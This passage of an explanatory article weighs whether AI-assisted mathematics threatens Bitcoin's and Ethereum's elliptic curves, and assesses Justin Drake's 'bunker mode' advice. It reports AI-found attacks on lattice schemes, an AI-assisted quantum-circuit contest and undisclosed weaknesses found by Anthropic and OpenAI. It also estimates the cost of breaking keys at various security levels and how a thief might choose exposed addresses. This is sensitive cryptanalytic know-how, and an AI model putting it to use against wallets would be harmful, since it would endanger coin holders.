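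None of these experts thinks the attack is usable today, but they differ in what they expect of it. Ryan, who works at the security company Trail of Bits, advises people who use the standards to do nothing for now, because they are more likely to harm themselves by changing their systems in a hurry. He expects experts to need weeks or months to reassess the strength of the keys. CIRG thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements soon, but doesn't know whether they will make real systems easier to break. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, at the highest security level that each application can support. Anthropic said that the result had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards. It also reportedly said that its method could not be extended into a practical threat, a stronger claim than CIRG was willing to make.

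The other findings were more reassuring. Unstructured lattices lack the extra symmetry, and Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems that use them. Some of its results strengthened the theory behind those systems, which CIRG counts as meaningful evidence of their security. Anthropic also found no better attack using ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured. CIRG mentions slightly faster attacks of this type on structured lattices, but these come from the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, which also led to the Bochum researchers' impractical algorithm for elliptic curves.

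The contrast between the two kinds of lattice fits Drake's argument. Designers added structure to make keys and signatures smaller, and the best attacks ignored that structure for years, until an AI-assisted project found a way to use it. Drake suspects the same of short elliptic-curve signatures. But his October warning was about ordinary computers, and the lattice papers do little to support that warning. Anthropic looked for a classical attack on structured lattices and reported that it found no improvement.

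CIRG also asked AI companies to publish their failures, including which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had put into each. Such a list for elliptic curves would help settle how likely Drake is to be right. If a company reported that it had spent millions of dollars running its best model on secp256k1 without reducing the curve's security by a single bit, that would be much stronger evidence about the curve than any number of solved problems in other fields. No company has published such a report.

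### Cheaper quantum circuits

The most thoroughly documented AI work on secp256k1 concerns quantum computers. Drake helped run a public contest in which more than a hundred people, most of them assisted by AI agents, tried to design a better circuit for adding two points on the curve. Shor's algorithm repeats this addition many times, so improving the circuit reduces the resources needed for the whole attack. The score was the number of logical qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates, and lower was better. According to *ECDSA.Fail*, the contestants used general-purpose coding agents with no special training for the task.

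| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,715 | 3,960,753 | 10.75 billion |
| Best by 26 July 2026 | 1,151 | 1,299,453 | 1.50 billion |
| Best reported later | 1,321 | 952,707 | 1.26 billion |

By 26 July the contestants had cut the score by 86%. Their best circuit scored half the 2.99 billion of the point-addition circuit that Google had kept secret in March. However, the contest made the task easier by treating one of the two points as an ordinary known value, whereas in an efficient version of Shor's algorithm that point is in a superposition of many values. When the organisers adapted the circuit to handle the superposition, its score rose to about 1.96 billion after allowing for occasional errors. That is still about a third below Google's, although the two teams don't count resources in quite the same way.

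These gains bring Q-Day closer if someone builds a suitable quantum computer. They don't help an attacker who has only ordinary computers, so they don't affect any wallet today.

The contest also suited AI unusually well. A program could score every submission automatically, so an agent could try thousands of small changes and keep the ones that helped. The contestants published their designs, including the failures, and built on one another's work through more than 400 accepted improvements. Even then, the organisers concluded that the agents had complemented human judgement rather than replaced it. Searching for a classical attack on secp256k1 gives much less feedback. A program can check a finished attack at once, but when an idea fails, researchers usually can't tell whether it came close.

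### A neural network that memorised keys

Erickson (2025), in *MAGE*, took a more direct approach by training a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict private keys from public ones. She used full 256-bit keys on the curve P-256, also called secp256r1. The subtitle of her preprint includes the phrase "cracking elliptic curve cryptography", but her results suggest that this approach does not crack it.

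Erickson trained the network, which had 784 million adjustable values, on 100,000 pairs of keys. After 14 passes through them, it could reproduce the private keys with 99% accuracy. On keys it hadn't seen, it got 0.42% of the bytes right, close to the 0.39% expected from random guessing, since each of a private key's 32 bytes has 256 possible values. The network had memorised its examples and learned nothing useful about the curve. Erickson then gave it 35 million new random keys over the course of its training and saw no improvement.

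She nevertheless argues that memorising keys is a threat in itself. She estimates that a model could memorise enough pairs to break half of all private keys with about as much work as breaking 100 keys in the usual way. This estimate misuses the birthday paradox, which explains why two people in a small group often share a birthday. Any two people in the group can match, whereas a thief has to match one particular victim. To have an even chance of that, a model would need to memorise half of the roughly 10⁷⁷ possible keys. A model that had memorised 10²¹ pairs, which Erickson also considers, would hold only about one key in every 10⁵⁶.

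The experiment is weak evidence that elliptic curves are safe, because nobody would expect a small network to discover deep mathematics by looking at random keys. Mythos Preview instead found its attack on HAWK by reading the research literature, reasoning about the mathematics and testing ideas with software. An AI system would probably have to work like that to find a weakness in an elliptic curve.

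### The unpublished weakness

The strongest evidence that AI can do so is a result that few people have seen. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The American agencies had announced these discoveries three days earlier. The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They did not name any algorithm or give figures for the cost or the size of the gain, and said they would not publish their methods.

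This time the companies were describing cryptography that people rely on, whereas HAWK was only a candidate and the July attacks on ciphers covered only shortened versions. The companies wrote that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public", but in a notice on 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both companies have also brought forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. The move is expensive and disruptive, so they probably consider the weaknesses more serious than a galactic algorithm.

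On 7 December the New York Times reported that the finding involves elliptic curves. According to Stone's *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness* (2026), the newspaper's sources said that Anthropic found the weakness in October and that OpenAI largely reproduced it in November. Some said the attack was not merely theoretical. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) notes that the attack doesn't need a quantum computer. The Times could not determine how severe the weakness is.

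If these sources are right, an AI model found a classical weakness in some elliptic curves in the same month that Drake warned of one. That month, Anthropic also told readers of its post on the NIST curves that there was "no action to be taken", referring to the origin of the seeds. The companies are keeping the exact dates of their discoveries secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic already knew of the weakness.

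The most important unknown for bitcoin holders is which curves the attack affects. One of the newspaper's sources said the attack appeared to work only on a weaker version of the standard. If "weaker" means shorter, secp256k1 might be affected, because it is the same length as P-256. If the source meant curves with a special property, such as a usable pairing, secp256k1 could be unaffected.

Other organisations have since warned about particular curves, but their warnings don't settle the question either. On 3 December Google announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to the authorities that vouch for the identity of websites. It cited "increased urgency" in the move to post-quantum cryptography but did not mention an attack.

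Three days later the Ethereum Foundation warned that BN254 "should now be treated as insecure", even against attackers without a quantum computer. 채 (2026), in *이더리움재단 "BN254 안전하지 않다"…L1은 무사한데 토네이도 캐시 이용자엔 인출 권고*, reports that Drake and his colleague Antonio Sanso issued the warning. The foundation told users of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where coins came from, to withdraw their funds. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reports that the foundation considers Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets safe.

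Drake's warning about BN254 was a notable change. Public estimates had put the curve's security at 100 to 110 bits, and four days earlier he had reportedly still considered that level beyond any state's ability to break. Either he had come to believe that BN254 offers much less than 100 bits, or he had decided that its safety margin was too small to rely on while the details of the new attack were secret. Nobody had publicly demonstrated an attack on BN254 by 8 December.

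On 3 December Drake also said that Bitcoin's curve, secp256k1, could no longer be treated as beyond doubt. The news site Unchained reported this under the headline "Justin Drake says AI found an attack on Bitcoin's curve", which is much stronger than the remarks Stone quotes. Drake called his numbers "speculative best guesses" and said that people with less than $10 million "need take no action for now". No company, agency or Bitcoin developer has shown an attack on secp256k1.

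## How far is a practical break, and does “months” follow?

Basis Desk's *Drake Warns of AI Threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum Curves* (2026) reports that on 3 December Drake guessed an attack found by AI could lower secp256k1's security from 128 bits to roughly 85. He conceded that nobody had disclosed how long the attack takes to run. His figure matches the rumoured N/3 attack that Cook described two days later, but the two men may well have heard the same rumour, so neither account confirms the other.

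Even at 85 bits, the curve would withstand the kind of break Drake described in October, which recovers a private key in about a week on existing hardware.

### What a week of computing can do

A developer known as RetiredCoder has published a program that performs about 8 billion point operations a second on one Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. A cluster of 12,500 such cards would perform about 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 6 × 10¹⁹ (roughly 2⁶⁶) in a week. The standard attack on secp256k1 takes about 2¹²⁸ operations. Breaking it in a week on this cluster would therefore require an attack about 2⁶² times faster, a factor of nearly 5 billion billion.

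The table shows how long this cluster would need to break one key at different security levels, and what the computing would cost at an assumed rent of 30 cents per card per hour. Both estimates assume that a step of any new attack takes no more computing than a step of the present one. The thresholds for states and for GPU clusters are Drake's, as EconoTimes reports them.

| Bits of security | Time per key | Cost per key | Significance |
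|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100 million billion years | $3.5 × 10²⁴ | Roughly today's public estimate |
| 100 | 400 million years | $13,000 trillion | Beyond any state, according to Drake |
| 85 | 12,000 years | $400 billion | Drake's December guess for secp256k1 |
| 80 | 380 years | $13 billion | Perhaps within a state's reach, according to Drake |
| 66 | About a week | $770,000 | A break by Drake's October definition |
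| 60 | 3 hours | $12,000 | Within reach of a large GPU cluster, according to Drake |

Drake's 60-bit threshold is cautious. About 240 cards could complete 2⁶⁰ steps in a week, and a large AI company has far more. But extra hardware does little to close the gap from 128 bits, because a cluster ten times as big reduces it by only a little over three bits.

A state could also build chips for this one task, as Bitcoin miners have done for hashing. In 2025 the miners' combined speed passed 10²¹ hashes a second. If a state built an equally large set of chips, and each step of the attack took a thousand times as much work as a hash, it would need about two weeks for 2⁸⁰ steps, just over a year for 2⁸⁵ and 40,000 years for 2¹⁰⁰. On these assumptions, Drake is right to place the limit of a state's power between 80 and 100 bits. His guess for secp256k1 is near the bottom of that range, where a very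 determined state might recover a few keys but a criminal could not.

A thief would also compare the cost of an attack with the amount the address holds. At the rent assumed in the table, an address holding $10 million would not be worth attacking until the curve's security fell to about 70 bits.

### The largest keys solved so far

Researchers have run the standard attack on much smaller curves. In 2002 a project led by Chris Monico solved Certicom's 109-bit challenge in 549 days with about 10,000 computers. In 2009 Joppe Bos and colleagues solved a 112-bit curve in about 2⁵⁶ steps on a cluster of more than 200 PlayStation 3s. In 2017 Takuya Kusaka and colleagues used 2,000 processor cores for about six months to solve a 114-bit curve from the same family as BN254.

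Every two extra bits of curve length double the work, so secp256k1 needs about 2⁷² times as many steps as the 112-bit curve. The record rose from 79 bits in 1997 to 114 bits in 2017. At that pace, it would reach 256 bits near the end of this century.

Puzzle hunters have done even larger calculations on secp256k1 itself. In 2015 an anonymous person sent bitcoin to a series of addresses with deliberately short private keys, as a public test of how much computing power people could muster. In September 2024 someone recovered a key known to be exactly 130 bits long. Only about 2¹²⁹ numbers have that length, so the search took about 2⁶⁵ steps. An ordinary wallet's key can lie anywhere in the full range, so finding it would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack that reduced this to 2⁶⁵ or 2⁶⁶ steps would be practical, because somebody has already done about that much work for a prize of 13 bitcoin.

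These records measure progress in hardware and software, because everyone who set them used a variant of the same square-root method. Nobody could have used them to foresee a new mathematical idea. Someone who found a much faster method could go from 114 bits to 256 without solving any sizes in between.

### Why a better formula may not help

The number of bits of security depends on how many steps an attack takes at 256 bits, but mathematicians often publish only how the number of steps grows with the size of the curve. Suppose a new attack on a b-bit curve takes 2^(b/3) stages, whereas the standard attack takes 2^(b/2) steps. At 256 bits, that is about 2⁸⁵ stages for the new attack and 2¹²⁸ steps for the standard one. If each stage takes a thousand steps, the new attack takes about 2⁹⁵ steps, which would be a serious break. If each stage takes 2⁵⁰ steps, the total is about 2¹³⁵, and the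 standard attack is still faster. On a 600-bit curve, however, even this slow version would beat the standard attack, taking 2²⁵⁰ steps instead of 2³⁰⁰. "N/3" would be a fair description of the attack in either case, so Bitcoin owners can't tell from the rumour alone whether they have lost any security.

The number of steps in an attack also doesn't show how much memory it needs. The standard attack needs little memory and can easily be split among any number of machines. An attack that had to store 2⁸⁵ points at 32 bytes each would need about 10²⁷ bytes, far more than all the storage on Earth.

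Drake replies that constants, the fixed factors that such formulas leave out, tend to fall once people start working on a method. He made this point about Anthropic's lattice attack, which is far from practical. According to EconoTimes, he thinks such a result could damage confidence in a standard even if nobody ever turned it into a working attack.

History gives Drake some support. In 1988 John Pollard proposed a new way to factor numbers of a special form. Others extended it to all numbers, but at first nobody knew whether the general version would ever beat older methods at the sizes people used. By 1996 a team had used it to factor a 130-digit RSA number, and every later record for general numbers has used the same method. Similarly, the estimated number of Toffoli gates in a quantum circuit for attacking secp256k1 has fallen about 6,000-fold since 2017, with no change to the basic algorithm.

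But constants don't always fall far enough to make an algorithm practical. Since the 1980s mathematicians have found asymptotically faster ways to multiply matrices, and none of the record-setting methods has become useful in practice. The standard attack on secp256k1 has barely improved either. Two symmetries of the curve together reduce the number of steps by a factor of about 2.4, a little over one bit of security, and by Shoup's theorem further tinkering can't achieve much. That limit wouldn't apply to a new attack that used the coordinates of the points, and nobody could say in advance how much such an attack could be improved.

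If Drake's 85 bits is right, an attacker would still need a further speed-up of about 2¹⁹, or 500,000, to recover a key in a week on the 12,500 cards. The 6,000-fold improvement in quantum circuits, which is between 12 and 13 bits, took nine years, but Mythos Preview cut 26 bits from the smallest version of HAWK in 60 hours. Both are poor guides to an attack that nobody outside a few organisations has seen, but given such different rates of progress, an expert could reasonably expect either a long wait or a short one.

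### Who disagrees, and about what

Yehuda Lindell, the Coinbase cryptographer who dismissed Drake's idea as FUD, said in October that there was "no evidence whatsoever" that the mathematics of elliptic curves had weakened. According to Stone, he also argued that an AI's ability to prove hard theorems does not show that it can solve the particular problem behind ECDSA. The Block, a trade publication, reported on 8 October that Lucien Bourdon, an analyst at the hardware-wallet maker Trezor, had similarly noted that no credible published research had undermined ECDSA's mathematics.

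Both men described the public evidence correctly. Lindell's distinction between theorems and attacks is also sound, since most of OpenAI's results that month either proved that something was true or settled how hard a problem was. However, neither objection contradicts a warning about a worst case, and Drake could accept all of Bourdon's statement without changing his advice.

Later findings have also weakened some objections more than others. By the end of October, researchers in Bochum had an algorithm that beats the square-root method on extremely long keys, so Bourdon's statement that no published work undermines ECDSA must now be limited to the key sizes people use. The joint statement of 5 December did more damage to Lindell's second argument, because AI models have now found weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on and, if the New York Times' sources are right, in some elliptic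 curves. Lindell could still reply that none of this has affected secp256k1. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) notes that the reported finding does not establish a breach of Bitcoin.

The timing of the discovery shows that the absence of published research proves little. According to the Times' sources, Anthropic found the weakness in October, the same month Lindell and Bourdon gave their assessments, so they could not have known about it. Outsiders who say today that there is no evidence against secp256k1 also cannot see undisclosed results, though they now know that such results exist.

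Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins, had written in July that AI might undermine all the hard problems cryptographers rely on. He reportedly shared Drake's concerns, but Stone takes this from The Block and gives no details. Green could share the concerns without accepting "months", so his support is better evidence for the general risk than for the timetable.

Cryptographers were still divided after the NSA's announcement of 2 December. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Jonas Nick, a cryptographer who has long worked on Bitcoin's signature software, called the evidence for this "very thin", according to Basis Desk. Nick had a good case, because the evidence then consisted mostly of a list of recommended algorithms, private briefings and rumours. He spoke before the companies confirmed finding mathematical weaknesses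 and before the Times reported that these involved elliptic curves. Those reports strengthen Valsorda's conclusion about some curves, but they don't show that all 256-bit curves are affected.

People on both sides have interests at stake. Coinbase holds coins for millions of customers and would suffer from a panic, Trezor sells wallets that rely on ECDSA, and Drake is promoting an upgrade. These interests don't make them wrong, but they are a reason to give their arguments more weight than their confidence.

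### What failed searches are worth

Drake's case depends on how much people should conclude from forty years of failed attacks. A failed search is strong evidence that something doesn't exist only if the search would probably have found it.

Invented numbers can show how much the chance of experts missing an attack matters. Suppose someone starts with a 50% estimate that a practical attack on secp256k1 exists, and thinks that cryptographers would have had only a 10% chance of missing it in forty years. Their failure to find one should lower that estimate to about 9%. If AI's discoveries in other fields then persuade the same person that human experts often overlook shortcuts, and that the chance of missing an attack was really 50%, the estimate rises to about 33%, although nobody has learned anything new about elliptic curves.

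A failed search by AI would lower the estimate again. If a strong model searched thoroughly and found nothing, and had only a 10% chance of missing a practical attack if one existed, the 33% would fall to about 5%. The better AI is at mathematics, the more its failures should reassure owners. So if AI is superhuman, as Drake claims, a few months of failure by the best models could be stronger evidence of security than decades of failure by people.

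In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". But an attempt to break secp256k1 can't increase people's trust in it if they don't know about the attempt. Outsiders hear about some of the successes, with the details removed, and almost none of the failures.

Outsiders will also find it harder to make their own attempts. Anthropic and OpenAI said they were strengthening the safeguards that stop their models, including commercial ones, from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. The NSA has asked both companies to leave further work to small teams in close contact with the agency, according to the Times report that Slashdot summarises. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, adds that the agency is considering sweeping restrictions,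 including security clearances for the researchers. Such measures may keep an attack away from criminals, but they would also leave fewer independent people able to report that they had looked for one and found nothing.

Even the reports of failed attacks that CIRG asked for could hint at which curves are weak. If a company reported failed attacks on some curves but left out another, people might suspect it had found a weakness in that one. This may be one reason why companies have not published such reports. The NSA's list of recommended algorithms raised similar suspicions in December, when cryptographers tried to work out what was wrong with the curves it left out.

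### Does "months" follow?

If a practical attack exists and current AI models can find it, "months" is a reasonable estimate of how long they would take. Mythos Preview took only a few days each to find its attack on HAWK and the main idea of its AES attack, and the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis came 45 days after OpenAI's partial result. People who expect mathematical discoveries to take decades are relying on experience from before such models existed.

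That reasoning covers only how quickly a search succeeds when there is something to find. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed, but a fast method for recovering secp256k1 keys may not. Even the best possible method might take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which would still be too many for any state to break Bitcoin's signatures.

The speed of AI is also a reason not to keep the warning at "months" indefinitely. If current models could find an attack quickly, they would probably do so early, so each month of thorough but unsuccessful searching should lower the estimated chance of a break. But a new model might succeed where its predecessors failed, so a person could reasonably become more worried when a much stronger model is released and less worried as that model's searches fail. Drake has not explained what would lead him to lower his estimate.

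Nobody publicly broke ECDSA in the two months between his October post and the Times report, but that is only weak evidence against his argument. Suppose someone in October put the chance that a practical attack exists at 10%, and thought that, if one did, there was a 10% chance each month that somebody would find and reveal it. After two months without a public break, that person's estimate should fall only to about 8%. After two years without one, it should fall below 1%.

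Secrecy makes months without a public break even less informative. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies consulted the government on "what to disclose and when". If a discovery had only a 2% chance of becoming public each month, two months of silence would lower the estimate only from 10% to 9.6%. Thieves, however, would have to move coins on a public ledger to profit. The lack of a public break is therefore better evidence that no criminal has a working attack than that no company or government has one.

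The December disclosures should change people's estimates more than the two quiet months did. If someone thinks such news was twice as likely if secp256k1 has a practical weakness as if it doesn't, an estimate of 8% should rise to about 15%. The factor of two is a guess. It would be higher if the affected curves resemble Bitcoin's, and could drop below one if the companies announced that the attack worked only on curves with some special property.

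Officials with access to more information have tried to calm the public. An unnamed American official told Caputo and colleagues, "Bank accounts are not being drained." Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said there was no current concern that criminals using AI could carry out an attack. According to Slashdot, he expected this to remain "the domain of national security". If he was referring to the computing power needed to run the attack, his remark suggests an amount closer to Drake's 80-bit threshold than to 60 bits. But he may have meant that only a state could discover the method. American officials reportedly fear that China could use enormous computing resources to discover it.

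These reassurances are compatible with Drake's warning, because "no immediate threat" describes the present and Drake was describing what might happen over the following months. But they make it less likely that anyone already had a cheap attack on ordinary wallets when the officials spoke, unless the officials were misleading the public or did not know about it.

Drake attached no probability to his worst case, so neither a break nor its absence would show how well he had judged the risk. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance by a stated date can still be right if nothing happens, but people can compare a series of such forecasts with the results. Drake has given a forecast of this kind for quantum computers but not for AI.

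### Forecasts, prices and deadlines

According to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security* (2026), Drake said that a new way to attack blockchain cryptography might appear in 2027 or 2028 if AI improved mathematical analysis. Even if a weakness appeared in 2027, it might not let anyone recover a key in a week.

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya made an even looser prediction on the podcast *Moonshots* in October, saying of Bitcoin, "I think eventually it gets hacked and then it goes to zero." According to Stone, Palihapitiya imagined someone using AI to empty the wallet of Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, betting that the price would fall, and then announcing the theft. He gave no deadline and no technical reason to expect an attack on the curve.

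Prediction markets on bitcoin's price don't measure the chance of a break. On 3 December Basis Desk showed traders on Polymarket giving a 79.5% chance that bitcoin would fall to $50,000 by the end of the month, up 16 percentage points in an hour. The chance of a fall to $45,000 was 41.6%. Bitcoin was trading at $56,109, so the first bet would pay out after a fall of 11%, which a frightening headline could cause even if the curve were secure.

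In a prediction market on ECDSA itself, traders could bet on whether anyone will publicly recover a randomly chosen secp256k1 private key on ordinary computers by a given date. Even those odds might understate the chance that somebody can do it, because a thief or an intelligence agency would have good reasons to keep a successful attack secret.

The companies' 2027 deadline for their own move to post-quantum cryptography is another hint of what insiders expect, but they would have reason to hurry even if an attack were years away. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their critical systems even sooner, so they are preparing on a scale of months. They have to protect encrypted messages as well as signatures. An adversary can record encrypted traffic today and read it once an attack exists, so every month of delay adds to what it could eventually read. American officials fear that China already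 holds about fifteen years of such data.

Signatures are different, because a forged payment works only while the network still accepts the old scheme. If Bitcoin stopped accepting ECDSA the day before an attack became practical, the attacker would get nothing. So we can't infer from the companies' haste when they expect someone to be able to forge a signature on secp256k1.

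## What is “bunker mode”, and what would it protect?

Nobody outside a few organisations knows whether or when a practical attack on secp256k1 is coming, so Drake proposed a precaution that owners can take without knowing. In bunker mode, they move their coins to fresh addresses, whose public keys "remain hidden behind a hash", in the wording Torpey quotes.

### How it works

Suppose an exchange keeps 100 bitcoin at an address from which it has already made payments, so its public key is on the ledger. The exchange creates a new private key, derives a new address from it and sends all 100 coins there. It has to sign this transaction with the old key, but that reveals nothing new. It can keep receiving coins at the new address because receiving requires no signature.

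Paying is harder, because the signature that sends coins from the fresh address also reveals its public key. If the exchange sends 3 coins to a customer, it therefore has to move the other 97 too. Wise describes this as a full sweep into another unused wallet, ideally in the same block. Bitcoin makes the sweep easy, since a payer must spend each sum received in full, with any remainder returned as change. A single transaction can send 3 coins to the customer and 97, less a fee, to a second fresh address. If the first address has received several sums, the exchange must include them all, because the key to any left behind will be exposed.

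Drake's definition of a break allows a week per key, which is about 1,000 times Bitcoin's average interval between blocks. To crack a key before a payment is confirmed, a thief would therefore need about 1,000 times as many machines or an attack that takes about a thousandth of the computation. Against an attack that fast, bunker mode would protect only coins that never move.

Bitcoin users had heard this advice before. As Wise points out, Satoshi Nakamoto wrote in October 2008 that "a new key pair should be used for each transaction", though for privacy. Torpey quotes the Bitcoin journalist Juan Galt, who joked that "only an Ethereum developer" would think of this as bunker mode. Drake extended the advice to coins whose keys are already exposed, starting with the largest holders.

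### Who should move first?

In October Drake said companies including Binance, Robinhood and Tether should move their reserves, but without rushing. EconoTimes reports that by December he thought moving could help custodians and anyone with more than about $10 million or 50 BTC. He gave custodians eight to twelve weeks, according to an automated summary of another site's report on Basis Desk. But he wanted Binance to empty two exposed addresses "ASAP".

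The two thresholds don't match, since at the 3 December price $10 million bought about 180 bitcoin and 50 bitcoin cost about $2.8 million. The figure of 50 may come from Bitcoin's early years, when miners earned 50 coins for each block. Thousands of these rewards have never moved and have exposed keys, including most of those that researchers attribute to Satoshi. An address with fewer than 50 coins is a less attractive target than any of them.

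This is also why Drake expects thieves to reach small holders later. A thief who needs a week per key will start with the largest exposed balances, first at exchanges and then among the early miners' rewards. The oldest exposed coins total about 1.71 million, or roughly 34,000 lots of 50. At a week per lot, a thief with one cluster would need more than 650 years to take them all. According to Wise, Drake thanked Satoshi's wallets for shielding smaller investors in this way.

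The shield is weaker than that calculation suggests. Several thieves could work at once, and the standard attack takes less work per key when it breaks many keys together. A thief might also avoid Satoshi's coins because so many people watch them. If they moved, people would immediately suspect a break, the price would fall and developers would start on emergency measures. A thief who took 500 coins from a little-known company's reused address could expect people to blame an ordinary hack.

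Binance announced a plan to move bitcoin on 5 December, and by 8 December it had sent 340,525.76 bitcoin, worth about $15 billion, to eight new addresses, according to International Business Times' *AI Progress Ignited Crypto Security Fears* (2026). Each address holds nearly $2 billion on average. The public keys stay hidden as long as Binance only receives coins at these addresses. The first payment from any of them will reveal its key and expose the coins left there, unless Binance moves those coins at the same time. Spreading the bitcoin across more addresses would have limited the damage from a mistake.

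### What stays exposed

A new address isn't enough if its type shows the public key from the start, as Taproot does. Binance chose SegWit addresses, an older type that records only a hash of the key.

Ethereum users have a harder time than Bitcoin users. An Ethereum account works more like a bank account. If the owner pays 3 ether from a balance of 100, the other 97 stay in the same account, and anyone can now compute its public key from the signature. Moving the remaining ether takes another transaction, as does moving each type of token, and the owner has to keep enough ether in the account to pay the fees for these transfers. Loans, voting rights and permissions may also be tied to the old address, and some of them can't be moved. Torpey notes that Ethereum users typically reuse one account.

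An Ethereum account that looks fresh may also have already exposed its public key. Many other blockchains use the same address format, and people often use the same private key on several of them, so sending a payment on one network exposes the public key for all of them. Some websites ask users to log in by signing a message with their wallet. That signature never appears on the ledger, but whoever runs the website can compute the public key from it.

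The safety of coins in a smart contract, a program that holds funds on the blockchain and releases them under fixed rules, depends on more than the owner's address. Many contracts have administrators who can change the rules, and the administrators' accounts sign transactions regularly, so their keys are exposed. Moving to a fresh address doesn't protect a depositor if a thief can pose as the administrator. Other contracts rely on a different curve. Tornado Cash, for example, pays anyone who submits a valid proof of having made a deposit, and the proofs use BN254. Someone who could forge them could withdraw other people's money, even if those people had kept their own keys hidden. Abrams reports that the Ethereum Foundation therefore advised users to withdraw from the service altogether.

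Validators can't use bunker mode either, because the network needs their public keys on record to check the votes they cast on new blocks about every six and a half minutes. A thief with a validator's private key could sign two contradictory votes, and the network would then confiscate part of the validator's deposit. With enough keys, an attacker could disrupt the whole chain. Vitalik Buterin said in December that the validators' cryptography was no longer comfortably safe, according to *Buterin* (Halvorsen, 2026). Owners of ether can't reduce this risk by moving their coins.

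Yehuda Lindell raised a further problem in October, writing that a general break of public-key cryptography would let criminals impersonate bank websites and pass off malware as banking apps or entire operating systems. They could presumably do the same with wallet software. A fake update that copied private keys from the owner's device would expose fresh addresses as well as old ones.

Lindell also objected to Drake's trust in hashes, saying that "historically hash functions have been more broken than elliptic curves". He is right about the history, although most of those breaks were collisions, which don't help a thief find the public key behind an address. Bunker mode would still be useful if the hash turned out weaker than Drake thinks, because an owner who moves coins from an exposed address to a hashed one keeps the protection of ECDSA and adds that of the hash.

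### 6.26 million exposed coins

In October, Rafael Schultze-Kraft of the data company Glassnode counted about 6.26 million bitcoin at addresses with visible public keys, as Stone reports. That is about 31% of all bitcoin, up from 24.8% in early 2021. He grouped the coins by why their keys were visible.

| Why the key is visible | Bitcoin | Can the owner protect the coins? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner reused the address after spending from it | 4.33 million | Yes, by moving them, if the owner still has the key |
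| Very old format that records the key itself | 1.71 million | Only if the owner is alive and still has the key |
| Other formats that show the key, such as Taproot | About 0.23 million | Yes, by moving them to a hashed address |

The increase since 2021 is roughly 1.6 million coins. Hardly anyone has used the oldest format for years, so most of the increase must come from address reuse, which owners could have avoided with ordinary wallet software. Exchanges hold nearly 1.8 million of the exposed coins, or 57% of all coins on exchanges. The other 43% are behind hashes, so exchanges evidently know how to operate without exposing their reserves. Some companies may have kept fixed addresses for convenience, or to let customers see the coins are there.

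A handful of companies could therefore reduce the exposure more than millions of individuals could. If every exchange moved its exposed coins, the exposed share of all bitcoin would fall from 31% to about 22%. Binance's move alone would lower it to just over 29%, if all the coins it moved had been exposed.

The 1.71 million coins in the oldest format are harder to protect, because nobody can move them to a fresh address without their private keys. Researchers usually attribute about 1.1 million bitcoin to Satoshi, who disappeared in 2011 and has never moved them. Many other early miners have died or threw away their keys when the coins were worth almost nothing. These coins will stay exposed unless the network changes its rules, and the first people to move them may be thieves.

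Dormant coins aren't always lost, which makes it harder to decide what the network should do with them. In early December, International Business Times reports, an early miner moved 15,400 coins worth about $714 million for the first time in nearly 17 years. The miner may have wanted to sell them or to protect them. But 15,400 is less than 1% of the coins in the oldest format.

### Buterin's advice

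In October, Buterin advised against rushing, but he supports using fresh addresses where that is easy. According to Stone, Buterin said botched migrations had cost him more than hacks.

Buterin knows Ethereum better than almost anyone, so if he has lost money by moving it, a less expert owner in a hurry may do worse, although his is only one case and few owners have his wealth or expert help. People copy addresses wrongly, send tokens to contracts that can't return them, or write down the new wallet's recovery phrase incorrectly and find out only when the device fails. Nobody can reverse these mistakes. Criminals also exploit fear, and Stone quotes the Ethereum Foundation's December warning to "expect fake sites and fake recovery services".

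Large companies make different mistakes. Ishtiaque (2026) reports in *Binance Confirms $6.3B Security Breach, Freezes $3B in Assets* that in October, attackers used compromised internal access at Binance, and no new mathematics, to trigger unauthorised withdrawals on several blockchains, with an estimated impact of $6.3 billion. To migrate, an exchange has to bring out the keys to its deepest reserves, which it normally touches as little as possible, and that is the best moment for an intruder already inside to strike. Drake's eight to twelve weeks would leave time to rehearse the procedure, send small test amounts and have several people check each address.

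Since Drake also opposes haste and asks nothing of small holders for now, he and Buterin differ mainly over large custodians. Drake is more willing to have them move coins before anyone has published an attack.

### Qureshi's objection

Haseeb Qureshi, of the investment firm Dragonfly, first called Drake's warning "a very sober call" but later described bunker mode as "cryptographic doomerism". He argued that moving coins protects them only until they are moved again, and that safe coins would be worthless if thieves stole and sold all the others.

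A fall in bitcoin's price in December illustrated part of his point. By The Rupture Brief's account, bitcoin fell from $56,109 on 3 December to about $43,300 two days later. Nobody had used the new mathematics to steal any coins, but someone with 100 bitcoin in a perfect bunker would still have lost about $1.3 million, because bunker mode protects the number of coins a person owns, not their price.

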